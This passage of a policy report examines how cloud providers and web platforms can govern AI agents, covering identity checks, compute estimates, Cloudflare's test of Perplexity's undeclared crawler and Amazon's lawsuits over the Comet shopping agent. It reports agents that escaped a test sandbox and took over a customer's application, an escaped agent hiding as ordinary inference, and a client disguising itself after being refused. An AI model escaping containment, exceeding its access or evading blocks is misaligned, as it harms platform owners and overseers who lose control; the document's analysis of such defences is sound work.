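None of these checks limits what a sandbox can do after the customer has signed up. Modal offers customers separate controls for this, and its advice after the July incident included an IP allowlist, which lets only listed network addresses connect. An allowlist would suit a company whose own servers send all the jobs but would be impractical for a public application. Requiring a login is better there because the customer can see which user submitted each job and block that user.

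A login or an allowlist would probably have kept July's agents out of the application they took over, unless they had found valid credentials or a machine on the list. Limits on outbound traffic would have made the container much less useful to them even if they had got in.

A spending cap would have been less likely to stop them. Relaying commands takes little computing power, so four days of it might not have cost much.

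### What a provider can observe without reading customer data

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute providers should act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Providers would secure their machines, keep records, verify some of what customers report, and cut off those who break the rules. It says providers can do much of this with information they already have, without inspecting customers' code or data.

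A provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, because it has to send a bill. From this it can estimate how much computation the customer has done:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. If a customer runs 1,000 of them for 30 days at 40% of their peak, the total is about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the October 2023 order. The provider can calculate this without knowing what the model is learning.

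Heim and colleagues also think a provider can often distinguish training a model from running a finished one, which is called inference. A large training run typically keeps many chips busy for weeks and sends a lot of data between them. Inference can run on small groups of chips that work independently, and its load tends to rise and fall with the number of users.

These measurements are much less informative about agents. Eight H100s running for a day at the same 40% perform about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, far too few to stand out. If an escaped agent used them to run a copy of its own model, the provider would see an inference job much like one running a small company's chatbot. An agent that calls a model hosted elsewhere may not need a GPU at all.

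A provider can better detect a misbehaving agent by monitoring outgoing connections, failed logins to the provider's own systems, and sudden changes in the number of machines an account starts. This is less intrusive than reading a customer's files, though the list of services a customer contacts can also be confidential.

### Cost, privacy, resellers and providers abroad

According to The Record, cloud companies strongly opposed the identity rule, arguing that it would be costly and that sophisticated attackers would easily fool them with fake identities. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), whose members include large cloud companies, acknowledged the rule's security aim in its comments. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the benefit would justify the burden.

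The bureau estimated the annualised cost to industry at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide because the bureau did not know how many companies resell cloud services. Its low estimate assumed 25 affected firms, and its high estimate assumed 1,837, including every US telecommunications reseller. The average cost per firm is about $11,000 in the low estimate and $93,000 in the high one.

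A provider's cost would depend mainly on how many customers it had to check. The bureau expected an employee to spend an average of 20 minutes identifying each customer, verifying their identity and keeping records. At that rate, checking 10,000 new customers a month would occupy about 21 full-time employees. A host that gives away small amounts of computing time could not afford this, though automated checks would presumably cost less.

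Egan and Heim (2023) proposed checking only customers who use enough computing power to train the most advanced models. This would be cheaper and would spare almost everyone else, but it would miss most harmful agents, which need very little computing power. A provider concerned about agents should base its checks on what the customer wants to do, since a small machine with open outbound network access can be riskier than a large training run without it.

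Identity checks, like card requirements, mainly deter attackers who need many accounts, because each false identity takes money or effort to obtain. A determined criminal can still buy or steal an identity, and a more capable model may learn to use one convincingly.

Identity records also create a privacy risk, because hackers could steal them from the provider. The proposal would have limited access to employees who needed the records, and let a provider keep a description of an identity document instead of a copy. But it would have required two years of contact, payment and network records. A provider could reduce the risk further by having a specialist company do the check and return only the result, though that company would then hold the sensitive data.

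Resellers can hide the actual user from the provider. Under the proposal, US resellers would have had to identify their own customers, and US providers could have dealt only with foreign resellers that did the same. A provider with evidence that a foreign reseller had failed to do so would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

Many agent services rent sandboxes from a larger cloud provider and assign them to their own users. The cloud provider may know the agent service but none of those users. Giving the cloud provider every user's name would be intrusive, and for most purposes it would be enough if the service could identify and stop a particular user within minutes of a complaint. The cloud provider could require this in its contract and test it occasionally.

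Some companies warned the bureau that customers would move to foreign providers. The bureau's proposal excluded the foreign subsidiaries of US companies, which would have made switching easier. The November export rule partly avoids this problem because it covers American chips wherever they are, but it does not require foreign providers to identify small customers. US platforms will therefore keep receiving traffic from machines rented by people whose identities nobody has checked.

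### When the agent uses an honest customer's account

An identity check links an account to a person, but it cannot show who is giving the commands. If an agent takes over a verified customer's machine, the provider's records still name that customer, who has done nothing wrong.

| How the agent gets computing power | Whom the provider's records identify |
|---|---|
| Its owner lets it use an account | The owner |
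| It opens an account for its owner | The owner, if it gives accurate details |
| It opens an account with a false identity | An invented person or a victim of identity theft |
| It uses a stolen password or access token | The victim |
| It takes over a customer's exposed application | The customer |
| It escapes from a test on its operator's cloud account | The operator |

OpenAI's agents used the last two routes in July. OpenAI is a well-known American company, and verifying its identity would not have kept its agents inside their sandbox.

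Repeating the check would help in some cases. If someone in an unfamiliar location uses a stolen token to request 100 GPUs, the provider can ask the account's owner to confirm. An agent with the token would fail this check unless it could also read the owner's email or phone messages. The check would not protect an application that is already running, because a visitor who takes it over does not need to log in to the provider or request anything new.

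Accurate contact details are still useful during an incident. A provider that notices a tunnel from a customer's container can pause the container and ask whether the customer opened the tunnel. To get a quick answer, the provider needs a contact who is available at night and on weekends, which an identity document does not provide. Providers should ask for such a contact from every customer that runs strangers' code, and test that someone responds.

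## Perplexity's disputes with Cloudflare and Amazon

An identity check can show who owns an account, but not whether the owner may send an agent to use it. Perplexity, whose AI searches the web to answer users' questions, has had two public disputes over this issue. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused it of disguising its requests to sites that had refused them. In November 2025, Amazon sued it over Comet, a browser whose built-in agent can shop through a customer's account.

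Amazon has so far received much less help from US hacking law than it wanted, but platforms can still block such agents or prohibit them in their terms of service.

### Cloudflare's test with unlisted websites

Some of Cloudflare's customers complained that Perplexity could still read their sites after they had disallowed it in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated clients should stay out of. They had also set firewall rules to block Perplexity's two declared clients: PerplexityBot, which gathers pages for its search results, and Perplexity-User, which fetches pages to answer users' questions.

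Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe Cloudflare's investigation in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all automated clients in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's declared clients at the firewall. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the domains, Perplexity described their content in detail.

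Cloudflare found that after the firewall blocked Perplexity's declared client, another client requested the content. The second client sent the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac and used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range. Across all the sites it protects, Cloudflare attributed 20–25 million requests a day to the declared client and 3–6 million to the undeclared one. By those figures, between 11% and 23% of Perplexity's requests were undeclared.

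In the same test, by contrast, ChatGPT's client stopped after reading the restriction in robots.txt. When Cloudflare removed that restriction but showed a block page, the client stopped again, and no other client attempted access afterward.

Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added the undeclared client's fingerprint to a rule that blocks AI crawlers. Cloudflare's paid bot-management product had already classified all of this traffic as automated.

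Perplexity rejected the accusation in a blog post that month. It said its assistant fetches a page to answer a user's question, and doesn't store the page or train on it. It also said Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from Browserbase, the remote-browser company, for Perplexity's. Perplexity said it made under 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase, at most 1.5% of the undeclared traffic that Cloudflare reported.

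### Crawling a site or fetching a page for a user

Using new, unlisted domains was a good choice because hardly anyone else could have known about them. A request that followed a question almost certainly resulted from that question, whether the request came from Perplexity's own machines or a contractor's.

For the same reason, the test provides little evidence about crawling in the usual sense of copying pages in bulk before anyone asks about them. It shows that Perplexity fetched pages for a user, but not whether it kept them or used them for training.

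The test is also weaker evidence that Perplexity sent the millions of daily requests to other sites. Cloudflare identified those requests by a fingerprint, and it didn't report in its post how often the fingerprint misidentifies requests or how many domains and questions the test involved. If other Browserbase customers have the same fingerprint, Cloudflare could be right about its test sites while Perplexity is right about many of the other requests.

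A hub could run a more precise version of this test on its own site by creating a public page with a random address for each question, asking an AI service about that page, and recording every client that opens it. Repeating this with and without a block would show whether the block caused the change of client.

Perplexity's distinction between crawling and fetching is reasonable, because it isn't obvious why software shouldn't open a page for a user who may open it themselves. But the distinction doesn't excuse presenting the client as Chrome after a site's operator has refused it under its own name. By then the operator's wishes are clear, and the second identity prevents the operator from acting on them. ChatGPT's behaviour suggests that a service can fetch pages for users and still accept a refusal.

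### What robots.txt can and can't do

The robots.txt convention dates from 1994, and the IETF made it a standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. It was written for crawlers, and RFC 9309 states that its rules are not a form of access authorisation. A site operator who wants to keep a client out has to use something else, such as a login or a firewall.

It is also unclear whether the rules cover an agent that opens one page at a user's request. Perplexity has said in its documentation that Perplexity-User generally ignores robots.txt because a user requested the page, while OpenAI's equivalent obeyed robots.txt in Cloudflare's test.

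Amazon has used the file against both kinds of client. Modern Retail (2025) reported that in November 2025 the company added ChatGPT-User, which fetches live information for users' questions, and OAI-SearchBot, which supports OpenAI's search engine. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the change isn't legally binding and bots can ignore it.

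ChatGPT-User probably did comply, given Cloudflare's results. But robots.txt would have had no effect on Comet, which looks to a site like a customer's copy of Chrome. The file keeps out only clients that identify themselves and obey it. A hub can use it to keep well-behaved crawlers off resource-intensive pages, but shouldn't treat a client that ignores it as an intruder.

### Amazon's complaint about Comet

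Amazon first objected to Perplexity's shopping agent in November 2024. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written on Amazon's behalf, says Perplexity was then placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. Perplexity stopped, and agreed not to use agents in Amazon's store again unless the two companies settled on terms.

Perplexity's Comet browser works from the customer's own account. It runs on the customer's computer, and its assistant needs both the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow such products in its shop. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it.

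PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* summarises Amazon's account of what followed. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, and Kaba sent the letter on 31 October.

Kaba's letter gives several reasons for the ban. Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, and it didn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery. Security researchers had shown that malicious pages could manipulate it. Amazon also had to spend money finding and blocking Comet, and had to do so again after the update.

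The security and cost complaints would apply equally to a hub. The complaint about worse shopping is harder to accept as a reason for a ban, because customers can judge the shopping experience for themselves and stop using Comet.

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law, and its California counterpart. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly accessing customers' accounts and disguising automated activity as human browsing. Perplexity essentially argues that the customer may use the account and has asked the assistant to help.

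### "Authorisation" in US hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), enacted in 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by going beyond the access one has. It also lets some victims sue. Authorisation here means permission to enter a computer or part of one, regardless of the person's reason for entering.

The Supreme Court drew that line in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer who looked up a number plate for money had broken his department's rules but not the CFAA, because his login entitled him to search the database. By the same reasoning, breaking a website's terms isn't hacking if the terms only restrict how people use pages they may open. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that this defeats both of Amazon's CFAA claims, since they rest on contractual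 obligations.

Amazon relied instead on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Power Ventures had used people's Facebook accounts with their permission, and it continued after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. The court held that the users' permission was no longer enough. It compared Power Ventures to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box after the bank has banned them from the building.

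In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit said that the concept of access "without authorization" probably doesn't apply to pages anyone can open without logging in. That reasoning would cover a hub's public model pages, but not its private repositories and production systems, which clearly require permission.

### Rulings from March to September 2026

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
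| 9 March | The district court temporarily bars Comet's agent from Amazon's shop |
| Later in the spring | The Ninth Circuit suspends that order while it considers Perplexity's appeal |
| June | Three judges hear the appeal |
| 4 August | The Ninth Circuit cancels the order and returns the case to the district court |
| 10 September | The Ninth Circuit rejects Amazon's further attempt to block Comet |
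| 21 September | Amazon files an amended complaint |

The March order was a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case continues. The order stopped Comet from making purchases for Amazon's customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). The district court followed the logic of *Power Ventures*. According to *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, Amazon had withdrawn its permission and Perplexity's agents had continued to use customers' accounts.

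At the June hearing, the appeal judges were unsure who was entering Amazon's computers. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters them. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, which the law requires. Stockopedia carries a report of both remarks.

In August the Ninth Circuit decided that the user, not Perplexity, was the one accessing Amazon's computers. It called Perplexity's assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Because the CFAA applies to whoever accesses a computer, Amazon was unlikely to win against Perplexity. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of ordinary people who use agents. Courts are supposed to interpret ambiguous criminal laws in favour of the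 accused.

As ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) explains, this avoided the question of whether the access was authorised, which courts had spent years on in cases about automated copying of websites. The court therefore didn't decide whether a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. It also limited the ruling to the CFAA and its California counterpart, and to the evidence then before it about how the assistant used Amazon's site. It left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds.

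Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The July intrusion lends that argument some support, but the agents involved had no customer's permission to be there. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place.

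The ruling may not protect agents that run on their operator's machines. Comet runs on the customer's computer, so it was fairly natural to say that the customer, not Perplexity, was visiting Amazon. ChatGPT Agent and Meta's Muse use browsers in the cloud, where the operator controls much more of what happens. The law professor Eric Goldman, in a comment on McCarthy's post, expects courts to look closely at what a provider does for its users and to treat the provider as responsible if it does too much, though he notes that nobody yet knows how much is too much.

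### From hacking law to contract

Amazon has since shifted its focus to the terms its customers agreed to. On Sunday 20 September it blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, as Bishop (2026) first reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Customers who used Muse to shop received a message that access by an unauthorised AI agent breaks Amazon's Conditions of Use.

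*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' passwords. Meta says it keeps the passwords in secure storage, where Muse can use them but not see them. Constantin says Amazon's block of Muse and its amended complaint against Perplexity both rely on contract law rather than hacking law. In the complaint, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted.

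The August ruling leaves room for this approach. The court said in a footnote that Amazon could still "regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service for its users". It refused to order Perplexity to keep Comet out, but it did not order Amazon to let Comet in, so Amazon can still try to block the agent itself.

That puts more of the burden on users, because if the customer is the one accessing the site, the customer is also breaking its terms. Goldman worries that ordinary people could run into legal trouble because they didn't check whether every service they visit allows their software. This is another reason for a hub to warn an account's owner before punishing them.

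### Terms that hubs and clouds could use

Most agents that do anything important on a hub or cloud use an account whose owner has accepted the platform's terms. The platform can use those terms to forbid agents, require them to identify themselves, or limit what they do.

Amazon's Conditions of Use include Agent Terms that require agents to act openly, according to Kaba, but Amazon also wants to decide which agents it admits at all. Perplexity had little reason to comply, because Amazon had already told it that Comet's agent wasn't welcome, and identifying the agent would have made it easier to block.

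Colab and molab mostly take the third approach, banning activities such as mining. A general ban on agents would suit a hub poorly, because the hub couldn't enforce it reliably and most of what agents do there is harmless. It makes more sense to ban agents from particular actions, such as raising a spending cap or using a free GPU allowance reserved for people who are present.

Requiring a label is reasonable if the hub's own software adds it or the operator already signs its requests. The terms could forbid users to remove or falsify a label, and forbid an agent to return under another identity after a refusal. The second rule addresses the behaviour Cloudflare reported without requiring the hub to decide whether fetching a page counts as crawling. But a missing label shouldn't count as a breach by itself, since the user may just have an old version of the library.

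Contract limits are most useful when the harm comes from volume, and the terms can state that all of an owner's agents share one quota. Terms are weaker against someone who hasn't accepted them. A visitor who downloads a public model without logging in may never have seen the hub's terms, so the hub has to rely on rate limits and blocks. An agent's operator is bound only by its own agreement, not by its users' agreements. A clause about labels also won't deter an intruder with a stolen token.

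Strict terms can also stop useful work. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief with the American Civil Liberties Union in support of Perplexity, points out that journalists and researchers study platforms with automated tools, often through volunteers' accounts. The brief concerns hacking law, but a contractual ban could interrupt the same research. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) also supports Perplexity, and its co-signers include Mozilla and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open AI models. A hub could allow such research on request, with a contact address and a limit on volume.

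### Whether a platform is protecting its own products

Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon's ban was meant to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that the real issue may be the tens of billions of dollars in advertising revenue Amazon could lose, because agents don't respond to advertisements as people do. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, which keeps customers on its site.

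*When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* describes an even larger threat to Amazon, which is that people could start their shopping in an AI company's product and no longer use Amazon's search bar to decide what to buy.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is only partly fair, because a delivery app places orders in its own name, whereas Comet uses the customer's existing Amazon account. Amazon's chief executive has also said that the company is talking to developers of shopping agents, according to The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity’s Comet agent*.

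Amazon's other decisions fit either explanation. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. Amazon could be applying the same rule to all outsiders, or trying to keep out every serious competitor.

The Ninth Circuit gave some weight to competition when it considered the public interest. It said an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). This was a reason not to ban Comet while the case continued, and the court wasn't deciding whether Amazon had broken competition law.

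Cloud companies could face the same suspicion. Google runs Colab, offers its own agent there and currently also invites Claude Code and Codex. If it later gave those two less GPU time than its own agent, users would reasonably ask why. The Decoder reports that Perplexity rents computing from Amazon's cloud business and has promised to spend "hundreds of millions" there, which gives Amazon another way to put pressure on Perplexity. Amazon would find it very hard to defend using that contract to win a dispute about its shop.

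A platform can defend its limits more easily if it bases them on measured load or harm and applies them to its own agents too. If its own agent makes five requests per task and a rival's makes 50, a limit of 1,000 requests an hour would let the first finish 200 tasks and the second only 20. The rival could fix that by making fewer requests, but no change to its agent would lift a limit that applied to it by name. When the platform restricts a particular operator, it should also publish the reason and let that operator appeal to someone outside the team that builds the competing product.
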